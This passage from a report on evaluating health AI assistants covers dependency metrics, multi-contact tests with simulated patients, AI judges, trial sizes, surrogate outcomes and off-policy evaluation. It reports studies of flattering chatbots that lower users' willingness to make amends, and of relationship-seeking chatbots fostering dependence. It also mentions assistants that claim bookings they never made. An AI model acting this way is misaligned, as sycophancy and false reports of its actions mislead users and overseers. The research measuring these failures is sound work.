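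Kirk and colleagues' data suggest that this is more than a theoretical problem. They sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their attachment to it rose or fell over the month:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Attachment fell or did not develop | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Attachment rose in 68.2% of participants, and about a third of those liked the chatbot less than before. The team regards growing attachment combined with declining liking as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, and one for every 11 when relationship-seeking versions are used for emotional conversations. A measure of how much people want to return would not distinguish these people from those who simply enjoy the chatbot.

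Satisfaction has a similar weakness. Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total, in which an AI either endorsed or criticised someone's behaviour in a personal conflict. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict they read about. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own. People who got the flattering AI rated its answers 9% higher in both experiments and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also had more trust in its performance and morality. Yet they were 28% less willing to apologise or put things right in the imagined conflicts, and 10% less willing in the real ones.

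In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the other AI to treat the person's actions as unjustified. Some of the gap may therefore come from people disliking criticism, and a more balanced adviser might have done better. But health assistants sometimes have to deliver unwelcome messages, for instance about drinking, and a reward based on satisfaction would penalize them for it.

Session length is just as hard to interpret. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people with the engaging voice talked longest, averaging 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. They were less emotionally dependent than text users after adjusting for time spent. Among users generally, though, those who spent more time were more dependent. A developer who saw only a rise from 4.4 to 6.2 minutes could not tell whether it came with more dependence or less.

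Measuring engagement still has some use. An assistant can't help people who give up on it, and a sudden drop in use may mean that it has become slow or irritating. Developers can also check whether people return for a particular purpose, such as an agreed review. That is more informative than the total number of visits, but it doesn't show whether the review helped.

### Measures that could separate help from dependence

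Other measures should change in different directions depending on whether an assistant helps people or makes them dependent. The table shows the expected pattern, which researchers still need to confirm for health assistants.

| Measure | If the assistant helps | If it fosters dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits | Rise while there is a problem to deal with | Rise |
| Satisfaction | Rises | Often rises, at least at first |
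| Session length | Rises for complicated problems | Rises |
| Following wrong advice | Falls | Stays high or rises |
| Seeing a clinician when necessary | Happens sooner | Happens later or not at all |
| Managing without the assistant | Gets easier | Gets harder |

Reliance on wrong advice comes closest to measuring calibration. A simple score is the share of right advice that someone follows minus the share of wrong advice they follow. Person A scores 0 and Person B scores 50 percentage points, although both follow the same amount of advice. If the score counted only wrong advice, an assistant could do well by being so unconvincing that nobody followed any of its advice. In their reliance scale, Kirk and colleagues asked whether people acted on the chatbot's advice but not whether the advice was right.

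Bean and colleagues' experiment showed that people often can't tell when advice is wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that people called the flattering AI objective about as often as the critical one. Cao and colleagues suggest that assistants should express uncertainty openly, which would help only if the uncertainty matched the actual risk of error. Researchers can't ethically give patients harmful advice to see who follows it, but they could use imaginary cases or study real corrections. For example, if an assistant tells people in June that its May advice about ibuprofen was wrong, its developers can ask how many changed what they were doing.

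Contact with clinicians is easier to count but harder to interpret. To join Cao and colleagues' study, patients had to expect several clinic visits in the coming month. Three of the 25 made none, including a 21-year-old with chest pain and palpitations. Her symptoms may have settled, or a reassuring chatbot may have delayed her care, and the visit count fits both explanations. In the AMIE study, two patients missed their appointments, and the researchers read their medical records to find out why. One had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts, so the clinic had to cancel her video appointment. Both later saw their doctor and came to no harm. A useful measure would need this kind of review to count late care for a serious symptom as a failure without penalising an assistant for sparing someone a needless visit.

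Contact with friends and family may matter too, since they are often the first to notice that someone is ill. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots with no chatbot at all. People generally preferred to take advice from those close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. Feeling understood explained much of the shift, but greater certainty did not. The effect is small and concerns where people wanted to seek advice, which may differ from where they went.

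Researchers can test whether people manage alone by taking the assistant away for a while. After two months, they might remove it for two weeks and check whether the 52-year-old still measures their blood pressure correctly and knows which readings need a doctor. The Mexican trial of a mental health app included a similar test, and users who lost access to most of the app did no worse than those who kept it. A quicker check is to ask people to explain the plan in their own words. Clinicians already use this technique, called teach-back, and Cao and colleagues recommend it for chatbots.

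Independence is not the right goal for everyone. A person with failing memory may need medication reminders for life, and relying on them is no more harmful than relying on glasses. An assistant rewarded only for how well people manage without it could also withdraw its help too soon. The fair comparison is with how well the same person would have managed had they never used the assistant, and estimating that requires a control group.

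## Testing a health assistant over several contacts

Finding out whether an assistant corrects in June a mistake it made in May requires testing it in both months. Most tests are shorter. Some score one answer, some score a whole conversation, and a few score a series of conversations with the same person, held days or months apart.

### An answer, a conversation or a series

A test can contain a long conversation and still score only one answer, as HealthBench does. If the 52-year-old mentioned ibuprofen earlier, the score can show that the model overlooked it, but not whether the model would have asked about medicines itself, because whoever wrote the conversation had already included the ibuprofen.

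Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, used both short and long tests to develop a video version of Google's AMIE. The short tests resembled the unit tests programmers run on single pieces of code. In one, a patient raises their right hand and asks what they are showing, and the answer must name the correct body part and side. Such tests suit history-taking poorly because, although an assistant should always ask where a stomach pain is, the right moment to ask varies between conversations. The team therefore simulated entire consultations to test such skills.

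Multi-turn evaluation, which scores a whole conversation, can detect when an assistant never asks about medicines, asks the same question twice, or drops sound advice as soon as the person objects. If the assistant can book appointments, the evaluation can also detect when it claims to have made a booking but hasn't.

Some failures appear only in multi-session evaluation, where the same person comes back. The person may mention kidney disease in March, and the assistant may overlook it in August. It may also assume that the person still takes a drug they have stopped, or fail to follow up on an agreed plan. *MedEvoEval* (2026) similarly argues that when AI doctors learn from experience, so that earlier cases can change later decisions, a test has to follow the system across cases and check whether it still does well on the earlier ones.

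### Conversations with a simulated patient

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a recent study from Amazon, tests whole conversations. Ten models talked to simulated patients in 1,200 scenarios. A language model wrote each patient's history, medicines and reason for getting in touch, and another model played the patient. The assistant could see the medical record but had to ask why the patient had got in touch. It also had 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting repeat prescriptions. Using these tools changed the simulated clinic, so a slot that the assistant booked was no longer free later in the conversation.

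Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions: task completion, clinical safety, accuracy in using the tools, triage, helpfulness and conversational quality. They applied the same 102 criteria to every conversation. They were also given the patient's full story and a log of what the tools had done, so an assistant got no credit for saying it had booked an appointment when it hadn't. A score of 3 counted as a pass. The table shows results for four of the ten models.

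| Model | Overall score (1 to 5) | Passed on safety | Passed on tool use | Passed on triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.25 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.22 | 99% | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 94% | 95% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.10 | 56% | 58% | 32% |

Even weak models usually sent patients with obvious emergencies for urgent care. The models did worse when a patient with a complicated history asked for something routine. For example, someone who takes several medicines and has worsening symptoms might ask only to change pharmacy, and the assistant would make the change without asking about their health. Triage scores were lowest when the patient was sceptical, stoic or terse. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the easiest and hardest personality was 0.79 points.

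The overall score is a weighted average in which safety has a weight of 2.0 out of a total of 8.3. An assistant that scored 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would get (2.0 × 1 + 6.3 × 5) ÷ 8.3, or 4.04, which is higher than six of the ten models scored. Vatanparvar and colleagues acknowledge that the average does not screen out unsafe assistants and recommend checking each dimension separately.

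Eight clinicians scored 75 of the conversations without seeing the AI judges' scores. The clinicians' and judges' scores were within one point of each other in 79% of cases for safety, 84% for triage and 93% for conversational quality. Clinicians agreed with one another about as often, in 63 to 93% of cases depending on the dimension. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, because it counts a 2, which fails, and a 3, which passes, as agreement. On safety, the judges scored conversations almost a full point lower than the clinicians did. Vatanparvar and colleagues consider this strictness an advantage in health care, but it means the pass rates would probably be different with clinicians as judges. The two models used as judges also took the top two places in the ranking, although they weren't told which model they were scoring.

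Conversations averaged only 6.5 turns, and each started with a new clinic. If an assistant promised to check the next week whether a prescription had arrived, the test ended before it could do so.

### Requiring every step in order

An average can hide a missing step, and it takes no account of when a step happened. Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues (2026), in *All Required, In Order*, propose a stricter rule. They divide a conversation into phases, such as confirming someone's identity or screening for warning signs. For each phase *j*, the evaluator records the turn *sⱼ* at which it first began, the turn *eⱼ* at which it was first properly completed, and a verdict, with a quotation as evidence. The conversation passes only if it meets two conditions:

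- Coverage: every required phase has a passing verdict.
- Safe order: for every safety-critical pair in which phase *i* must come before phase *j*, *eᵢ* < *sⱼ*.

The second condition uses the earliest start of each phase, so an assistant can't make up for starting a phase too early by returning to it later. In one of the team's two worked cases, an AI agent phoned an insurer to check a patient's benefits. The agent completed all the required phases, but the call failed because the conversation turned to coverage at turn 42, before the patient's identity was settled at turn 52. Scoring each answer separately would have missed this, because each statement was acceptable by itself.

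For the 52-year-old, "ask about kidney disease" could be a phase that must end before "suggest a salt substitute" begins. If the evaluator numbers turns continuously across contacts, the same rule applies when the assistant asks in March and suggests the substitute in August. But the answer from March may be out of date by August, so some phases would need an expiry date.

Kulkarni and colleagues, who work at two companies that build or monitor AI systems, illustrate the method with one staged medical interview and that one call. They don't report how often it catches real failures or raises false alarms. If too many pairs count as critical, ordinary conversations will fail for wandering, so the team suggests keeping the critical share to around 10% or less.

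### Three visits with AMIE

Google has gone furthest in testing an assistant over separate visits. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of the assistant, AMIE, with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases, each with three visits by text chat. Between visits, AMIE kept a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan. For each case, the same actor played the patient through all three visits with AMIE and all three with a doctor, without being told which was which. Specialists then rated the plans from each visit.

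| Specialists' favourable ratings | AMIE, visits 1 / 2 / 3 | Doctors, visits 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment precise enough | 94% / 90% / 91% | 67% / 70% / 70% |
| Treatment in line with guidelines | 89% / 91% / 93% | 75% / 76% / 81% |

AMIE's plans were also more often appropriate overall at the first visit (88% to 74%), but the difference was not significant at later visits. For monitoring and adjusting the plan, raters' preferences became clearer with each visit, with fewer ties. This supports testing over several visits, since a single visit would have given raters less information to judge by.

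The study was published in *Nature* in 2026, and its *Peer Review File* (2026) contains some useful objections. One referee asked whether the doctors could keep notes between visits, as AMIE did. If they couldn't, the comparison partly measured note-taking. The same referee later read some of the doctors' conversations and thought one doctor's behaviour was highly questionable, which would make AMIE look better than it should. Another referee questioned the reported significance (p < 0.001) of a result in which AMIE gave appropriate follow-up advice in 100% of cases and doctors in 98%. A difference of two cases in a hundred can't be significant at that level. A third referee was satisfied that the data supported the conclusions. AMIE's developers say it needs more work before clinical use, according to Nature Asia (2026).

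The bigger limitation for judging care over time is that each case was scripted. The script set in advance how the symptoms would change and how well treatment would work by the next visit, so even an excellent plan at the first visit could not make the patient healthier at the second. The visits were about two days apart, even when the scripted gap was two weeks. Palepu and colleagues therefore tested whether AMIE could resume a case and respond to new information, which follow-up requires, but not whether its advice worked.

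The three-visit test of Liévin and colleagues' agent was an automated version of this study, with simulated patients and an autograder. Training raised the agent's score for management reasoning from 80.1% to 88.4% and for communication from 83.7% to 92.2%. The automated version is much cheaper to repeat, but it replaces the actors with a model.

### From a framework to criteria

None of these tests defines what an assistant should do over months. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition with four layers, based on about 40 earlier studies of health care and of people who track their own health. Coherence means keeping a consistent and accurate understanding of the person. Continuity means returning to unfinished matters and keeping today's advice connected to long-term goals. Adaptation means changing the advice, and the assumptions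 behind it, when circumstances change. Agency concerns who takes the lead, and how that shifts as the person becomes more or less able to manage alone.

Lin and colleagues have proposed the framework but have not built an assistant around it or tried it with patients, and nobody yet knows whether assistants that satisfy it do people more good. But they suggest a check for each of its 14 parts, and most of these checks can become criteria that a grader applies to a record. The table gives criteria for eight of them, using the blood-pressure case.

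| Layer | Suggested check, in brief | Criterion for the 52-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Uses earlier conversations accurately | Takes the ibuprofen into account without being told again |
| Coherence | Keeps facts stable until someone revises them | Stops treating ibuprofen as current once the person has given it up |
| Continuity | Returns to unresolved matters | Asks about missing readings before the person mentions them |
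| Continuity | Counts partial progress | Uses the three readings taken instead of starting the week again |
| Adaptation | Responds to real changes but not to noise | Does not change the plan over one slightly high reading |
| Adaptation | Revises assumptions that no longer fit | Accepts that someone who distrusted tablets now wants them |
| Agency | Lets the person change its behaviour lastingly | Keeps to monthly messages after the person asks for fewer |
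| Agency | Reduces its help as the person gains skill | Lets the person interpret a reading before doing so itself |

The last criterion is weaker than the original check, which also requires that outcomes hold steady as reliance falls. A transcript contains no outcomes.

Two of the layers can also conflict, because an assistant that holds firmly to what it knows will be slow to notice a change, while one that revises everything will lose continuity. Lin and colleagues observe that it is easy to measure whether a system has stored something and much harder to tell whether it kept and revised the right things. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) suggests a partial solution. Its benchmark starts from the hospital records of 20 real patients and simulates 1,800 days of conversation. The scorer has a dated list of facts, hidden from the assistant, that marks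 which values were later replaced. This lets the scorer tell a forgotten fact from an outdated one. On 85.8% of the days, the assistant needs something the person told it between 1 and 25 days earlier.

### A five-contact test

These pieces are enough to sketch a test for the 52-year-old. It is an invented design and would need clinicians to check it. It runs over six simulated months:

| Contact | What the person writes | What the simulator holds back | What the assistant should do |
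|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First reading, day 1 | A home monitor gave 158/96. Should they worry? | Daily ibuprofen, and a father who had a stroke while taking blood pressure tablets | Find out about both, and agree on a week of readings and a day to review them |
| 2. Missing readings, day 10 | They have a sore throat | They took three readings and stopped because the numbers were frightening | Ask for the readings, find out why they stopped and agree on something easier |
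| 3. Side effect, week 6 | Their ankles have swollen since a GP prescribed amlodipine, a blood pressure drug | They stopped taking it two days ago | Ask if they still take it, check for danger signs and send them back to the GP |
| 4. Changed goal, month 4 | They now want to stay on treatment, and would like monthly messages instead of weekly ones | They have switched to another tablet and given up ibuprofen | Update the goal, the medicines and the schedule, and ask about the ankles |
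| 5. Warning sign, month 6 | How do they reorder tablets? Also, one hand was clumsy this morning | The hand was weak for ten minutes and their speech was slurred | Tell them to call an ambulance, before anything else |

The fifth contact hides a possible stroke behind an administrative request, the combination that models in Vatanparvar and colleagues' test handled worst.

Each hidden fact needs a trigger, so that every assistant must meet the same condition to learn it. Liévin and colleagues wrote such triggers for their simulated patients. The patient reveals some facts only if the doctor asks about that specific subject, not in response to a general question such as "anything else I should know?" In this test, the simulator might reveal the ibuprofen only if the assistant asks about painkillers or medicines bought without a prescription. It should reveal that the patient stopped the amlodipine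 if the assistant asks whether they are still taking it, but not if the assistant asks how treatment is going.

The assistant should have the stored notes or past conversations it would have in real use, along with any record the product can open. It should not see the simulator's instructions or the grader's list of facts. Developers could run the test twice more, once with the memory switched off and once with a perfect set of notes. If perfect notes remove most of the errors, the assistant's memory is at fault, but if the errors remain, the assistant had the information and used it badly.

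If an assistant can send messages between contacts, the test should let it send one on the agreed day. An assistant that promises a message it can't send should lose credit.

For the follow-up score, the grader could track five open matters: the week of readings, the ibuprofen, the easier plan from contact 2, the swollen ankles and the monthly messages. The assistant earns 2 points for dealing with a matter unprompted when it falls due, 1 for dealing with it only after the person brings it up, and 0 otherwise. For example, it would score 7 out of 10 if it asked for the readings (2), never learned about the ibuprofen (0), checked on the easier plan (2), discussed the ankles only when the person complained again (1) and kept to monthly messages (2).

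The total of 10 has to be fixed in advance. If it included only matters the assistant had uncovered, an assistant that never asked about medicines would have one less matter to follow up, and its score would rise to 7 out of 8. The scoring should also deduct points for reopening settled matters, or an assistant could collect points by asking about everything every time.

Contact 5 is better scored as pass or fail, with a rule about order like the one from Kulkarni and colleagues. An assistant fails if it asks about the ankles and explains how to reorder tablets before it mentions an ambulance, regardless of its scores on the other contacts.

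Every assistant faces the same five events, whatever it said earlier. That keeps the comparison fair, but an assistant gets no credit for explaining the readings so well that a real person would have taken all 14. The simulator could instead decide at random whether the person takes the readings, with better odds after a better explanation. But the designers would have to invent those odds, and the assistant would be rewarded for matching their guess. Finding out whether an assistant gets people to measure their blood pressure requires data on real users and their outcomes.

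### Whether simulated patients behave like real ones

Clinicians gave the conversations in PatientAgentBench an average of 4.78 out of 5 for realism, and 89% of their ratings were the top mark. Their main complaint was that patients occasionally used clinical jargon. These ratings show that individual conversations look plausible, but not that simulated patients withhold information, misunderstand and give up as often as real ones. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, simulated users did much better than people, and their results didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard.

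Developers have added rules to make simulated patients less cooperative. In Liévin and colleagues' simulator, the patient answers only the first of several questions asked at once and keeps replies under about 50 words. Some patients play down an emergency and, at the highest difficulty, continue to do so through several direct questions. These rules help find weaknesses, but they don't establish how common each behaviour is, so a pass rate with difficult simulated patients doesn't estimate the pass rate in a clinic.

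Simulating a patient over several contacts requires simulating how people change between them. Real people grow bored or more trusting, talk to a sister who took the same tablet, and misremember the last conversation. In PatientAgentBench a patient's personality stays fixed even within one conversation, which Vatanparvar and colleagues list as a limitation, since bad news might make a real patient more anxious. Actors can portray such changes, but they are paid to return and have no symptoms to worry about.

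Developers can check the simulator by putting some real people through the same contacts and comparing how many real and simulated people mention the ibuprofen without being asked, take the readings, and come back. If the rates differ, developers can adjust the simulator to match the real people. Even then, it would be reliable only for the kinds of people and advice in the comparison.

### Judges and accumulating errors

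A grader of the five-contact test has to read about 33 turns if the conversations are the average length in PatientAgentBench. Kulkarni and colleagues cite studies in which human reviewers' labels became less reliable as conversations got longer. Their remedy is to judge one small phase at a time and require a quotation for each verdict. This works well for things the assistant said but less well for things it left out, because a grader must read the whole contact to know that the assistant never asked about the ankles.

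Adding judges does not always help. When Vatanparvar and colleagues tried larger panels, weaker models made the verdicts less accurate, so they kept to two strong ones. They checked the judges against clinicians on single conversations, and that check would need repeating on complete series of conversations before anyone relied on AI judges to score them.

Errors also build up. If an assistant handles each contact correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it handles all five correctly in 77% of runs (0.95⁵). But errors are seldom independent. If the assistant wrongly notes at the first contact that the person takes paracetamol instead of ibuprofen, it will give poor advice about painkillers at every later contact and lose points several times for one mistake. Lin and colleagues warn of a subtler version, in which a reasonable guess comes to be treated as an established fact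 because the system keeps repeating it. Graders can record where each error began. Developers can then rerun the later contacts with corrected notes to distinguish an assistant that made one bad note from one that does badly throughout.

The simulator makes mistakes too. If 1% of its replies reveal something they shouldn't, about 28% of 33-turn series will contain at least one leak, and a leak at the first contact spoils any later results that depend on that contact. Liévin and colleagues have their simulator check each draft reply for eleven known faults, including excessive cooperation and knowledge that the patient couldn't have. For a longer test, somebody would also have to check that the patient's story in month six agrees with the one from day one.

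### What each added contact costs

The computing required grows faster than the number of contacts if the assistant rereads all earlier conversations each time. Five contacts of equal length then mean reading 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 conversations' worth of text, three times as much as five separate conversations. Replacing earlier conversations with summaries reduces the reading, but the results then depend partly on how good the summaries are.

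Human judgement takes much more time. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports how long people spent evaluating a Google research prototype that uses wearable data and medical records. Ordinary users made 1,700 ratings of single personalised answers in 13 hours, or about 28 seconds each. Professional health coaches took 90 hours to make 186 ratings of coaching conversations, or 29 minutes each. The tasks and raters differed, so the ratio of about 60 to 1 is only a rough guide. At 29 minutes per conversation, one expert would need almost two and a half hours to rate a five-contact series, and three experts each rating 100 series would need about 725 hours in total.

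A simulation can cover six months in minutes, but by the time a six-month test with real people ends, the developer may have replaced the model. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend running large numbers of automated tests first, then having experts review whatever carries the most risk. For the 52-year-old, that could mean thousands of single answers to check the medical facts, several hundred conversations to see whether the assistant asks about medicines, and a few dozen complete series of five contacts. Experts could then read contact 5 in every series, and the other four only where the AI judges disagree.

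## Tying evaluation and training to health outcomes

Outcome-linked evaluation judges an assistant by what later happens to its users' behaviour, wellbeing or health. It can show whether the assistant gets real people to measure their blood pressure, see a doctor and stay well, which a scripted test can't. Developers could also train the assistant on those outcomes, but that is much harder.

### Checking a model and training one

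A developer can test a model by randomly assigning users to the old assistant or the new one and counting emergency hospital admissions in each group a year later. This comparison doesn't require working out which of the assistant's hundreds of answers made the difference. But the developer has to count admissions the same way for everyone, including people who stopped using the assistant, because those it misled may be the first to leave.

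In training, the developer has to know which answers to make more likely. Gunjal and colleagues generated 16 answers to each question and compared their scores. Health outcomes can't be compared this way, because a real person gets one answer and nobody finds out how they would have fared with the other 15.

The outcome is also very little evidence of how good any single answer was. Suppose a better answer lowers a user's risk of hospital admission over the next year from 2.0% to 1.5%. If training rewards every answer whose user stays out of hospital, it rewards the better answer 98.5% of the time and the worse one 98.0%. A model would need a great many users to learn from that difference, and some of them would have to get the worse answer.

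Developers need people's permission to use their health data for training. Training also turns the outcome into a target, just as tying English family practices' pay to a checklist made the checklist a target. Developers would therefore need another outcome that isn't part of the reward to check that users really are healthier.

### Choosing an outcome

Outcomes that arrive early tend to be the easiest to manipulate:

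| Outcome | Delay | Noise | Relevance | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom scale, such as a depression questionnaire | Weeks | Moderate, since answers vary from day to day | High where the symptoms are the illness | High, since an assistant can influence the answers |
| Blood pressure | Weeks to months | High for one reading, lower for a week's average | Indirect, as a predictor of strokes and heart attacks | Moderate, since people can choose which readings to report |
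| Emergency admission | Months to years | High, since most people have none | High, though some admissions are good care | Moderate, since an assistant can discourage people from going |
| Death | Years | Very high in most groups of users | Highest | Low |

Hospital admissions are hard to interpret because good advice can lead to them. In the last contact of the invented test, the right advice sends the 52-year-old to hospital with a possible stroke. Good care should prevent more emergencies than it sends to hospital, but a low count could also mean that the assistant is keeping people at home who need hospital care. Deaths are unambiguous, but few of a chatbot's users die in any one year, and mostly from causes that no chatbot could have changed.

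### How many people, and for how long

The number of people a trial needs depends mainly on how rare the outcome is and how small an effect the researchers want to detect. If the share of people with an event is p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, then

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0344 ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 people per group. Because the difference is squared, an effect half as large needs about four times as many people.

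| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure 3 points lower, if people's readings have a standard deviation of 15 | 390 |
| Events fall from 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Events fall from 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 |
| Deaths fall from 0.20% to 0.15% | 110,000 |

These figures assume that the trial randomises people individually. A trial that randomises clinicians, as the Kenyan trial did, needs more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The usual correction multiplies the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between clinicians. With 90 patients per clinician and a ρ of only 0.01, the 10,800 becomes about 20,400.

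A company that runs a consumer chatbot can randomise individual users. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Two trial groups of 10,800 would together be fewer than one in 10,000 of them. The difficulty is finding out what happened to the people in the trial while the model they used is still available.

In July 2026, OpenAI's strongest model for paying users was GPT-5.6 Sol, and by September the company had launched GPT-6 Astra. A trial that spends three months recruiting, a year following people and three months collecting records would take a year and a half to produce results. By then, the results would mainly be useful as a record of an older model.

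Developers can partly avoid this by testing a feature that stays the same when the model is updated. For example, they could randomise whether the assistant sends users a message every Sunday asking for readings, and keep users in the same groups through every update. This would measure the message's average effect across several models, but not whether the newest model is better or worse than the last.

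### Randomising messages and sequences

A micro-randomised trial randomises the same person many times and measures what happens soon after each randomisation. The first HeartSteps study randomised whether its app sent a suggestion on up to 7,770 occasions across 37 participants. The researchers could compare each person's steps after a suggestion with their steps when none came, so differences between people mattered much less.

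Each Sunday, the assistant could decide at random whether to send the 52-year-old a reminder, and whether to explain why the readings matter for someone whose father had a stroke. The outcome would be whether the person took a reading within a day. With 300 people, the developers would have 3,600 randomised Sundays and an answer after 12 weeks.

They would learn which reminder prompts a reading, but not whether those readings prevent strokes. Repeated messages can also wear people out, so a trial that sends a reminder on half of all Sundays may overestimate how well a product that sends one every week would work. Lin and colleagues point out that existing adaptive programs are good at prompting a defined action, such as taking a tablet, but tend to treat the person's goal as fixed. If a person has decided to stop treatment, a better-timed reminder doesn't address that decision.

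When decisions only make sense as part of a sequence, researchers use a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), which randomises people again depending on how they respond. Suppose 800 people with high blood pressure are randomised to weekly or monthly messages. After two months, those whose blood pressure is still high are randomised again, to either a pharmacist's phone call or a more intensive message programme, and everyone else continues as before.

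This design measures the long-run value of a first step, so it can show that monthly messages do worse at first but better overall, perhaps because people who haven't tired of the assistant are readier to accept the phone call. But the later groups are smaller. If half the people in each arm still have high blood pressure, only about 100 enter each later group, which is enough to detect a difference of about 6 points in blood pressure but not a difference in events as rare as strokes.

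### Surrogate outcomes

Researchers who can't wait for strokes often measure blood pressure and assume that the strokes will follow. An early measure that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate. The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate must do for a test of the treatment's effect on it to be a valid test of the effect on the real outcome:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
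- The treatment changes the real outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the real outcome.
- Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the real outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate, with no side effects that reach the patient another way.

The best-known warning is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. CAST randomised patients whose extra beats had already been shown to respond to the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms,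 a risk that counting extra beats did not reveal.

Blood pressure has a much better record than extra heartbeats as a stand-in for health outcomes, because many drug trials have linked lower pressure to fewer strokes. But that evidence comes from drug treatment. If an assistant teaches people to sit quietly before measuring, their readings will be more accurate, and often lower, while their risk of a stroke stays the same. Measures such as replies, return visits or the number of readings taken are even less closely tied to stroke risk.

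In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed combining several surrogates to depend less on any single one. Researchers first use older data, in which both the early measures and the final outcome are known, to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the early measures. They then use the model to predict the outcome for everyone in the new trial. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect. In a job-training programme in California, a year and a half of employment data would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

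For an assistant, the index might combine blood pressure, smoking, kidney function, falls and whether the person is still taking their tablets. Suppose the predicted ten-year risk of a stroke is 6.4% with the old assistant and 6.0% with the new one. The estimated benefit is then 0.4 percentage points, and this estimate is available years before most of the strokes would happen.

The method still needs Prentice's demanding condition to hold for the early measures taken together. An index built on extra heartbeats alone would have given the drugs in CAST a good score. The method also assumes that the early measures predict the outcome as well in the new trial as they did in the old data. Training an assistant to raise the index could break that assumption, because the assistant may improve the measures in ways that don't appear in the old data. The index is safer as a quick check, with occasional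 long trials to test its predictions.

### Estimating outcomes from old records

To avoid a new trial, off-policy evaluation uses records of what happened under one way of making decisions, such as doctors' usual practice, to estimate what would have happened under another.

A common method reweights the patients. If doctors gave a drug to 20% of patients in a certain state and the new system would give it to 60%, each recorded patient who got it counts three times. Each one who didn't counts half, since the new system would leave 40% untreated where doctors left 80%. Over a series of decisions, the weights multiply. After ten such decisions, a patient who got the drug every time would count 3¹⁰ times, or about 59,000, and one who never got it would count for about a thousandth, so the estimate can depend almost entirely on a few patients.

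*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applied such methods to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The team sorted the doses into 25 combinations and trained a small language model to imitate the choices doctors had made every four hours. A separate value model learned from the records of 4,043 intensive care patients which choices tended to precede survival. At each decision, the language model proposes eight options and the value model picks among them.

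Pei and colleagues therefore never train the language model on patients' survival. They made this choice because the records contain outcomes only for the treatments doctors gave, and because it is hard to tell how much each decision during a hospital stay contributed to the result at the end.

The system scored 0.881 on 500 other patients and the doctors scored 0.667, on a scale where 1 means survival, −1 means death, and later results count slightly less. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.091 to 0.300. Taken literally, these scores would mean deaths fell from 15% to roughly 6%, which is hard to believe of a change in fluid and vasopressor doses. The team says the scores do not represent changes in mortality.

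Other results also raise doubts. The same method gave a policy of choosing doses at random a score of −1.498, worse than if every patient had died, and gave one variant of the system 1.022, better than if every patient had lived. When the team replaced the language model with a simpler numerical one, the gain was similar, but the weights were so uneven that the 500 patients provided about as much information as one or two equally weighted patients. The method also caps extreme weights, and for this version it capped nearly half the weights. At a second hospital, in Beijing, the system's advantage shrank to 0.058, with an interval that included zero.

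Doctors give more vasopressors to patients who look worse, and some of what they see never reaches the record, so better statistics can't remove the confounding. If sicker patients get more of a drug and die more often, the drug will look harmful unless the record shows why they got it. Pei and colleagues list unmeasured clinical factors among their limitations and say that the system needs testing on new patients before any clinical use.

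A chatbot's own logs are better in this respect. The model responds only to the text and data it receives, so its answer can't depend on something nobody recorded, such as a patient's grey face. The developer can store all of that input along with the probability of the answer the model gave. But two models almost never write the same long answer, so the logs usually contain no matching answers to reweight. Developers could instead run a micro-randomised trial, in which they sort answers into a few types, such as those that include an agreed day to review the readings and those that don't, and have the assistant choose the type at random with known odds.

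### Who could hold the data

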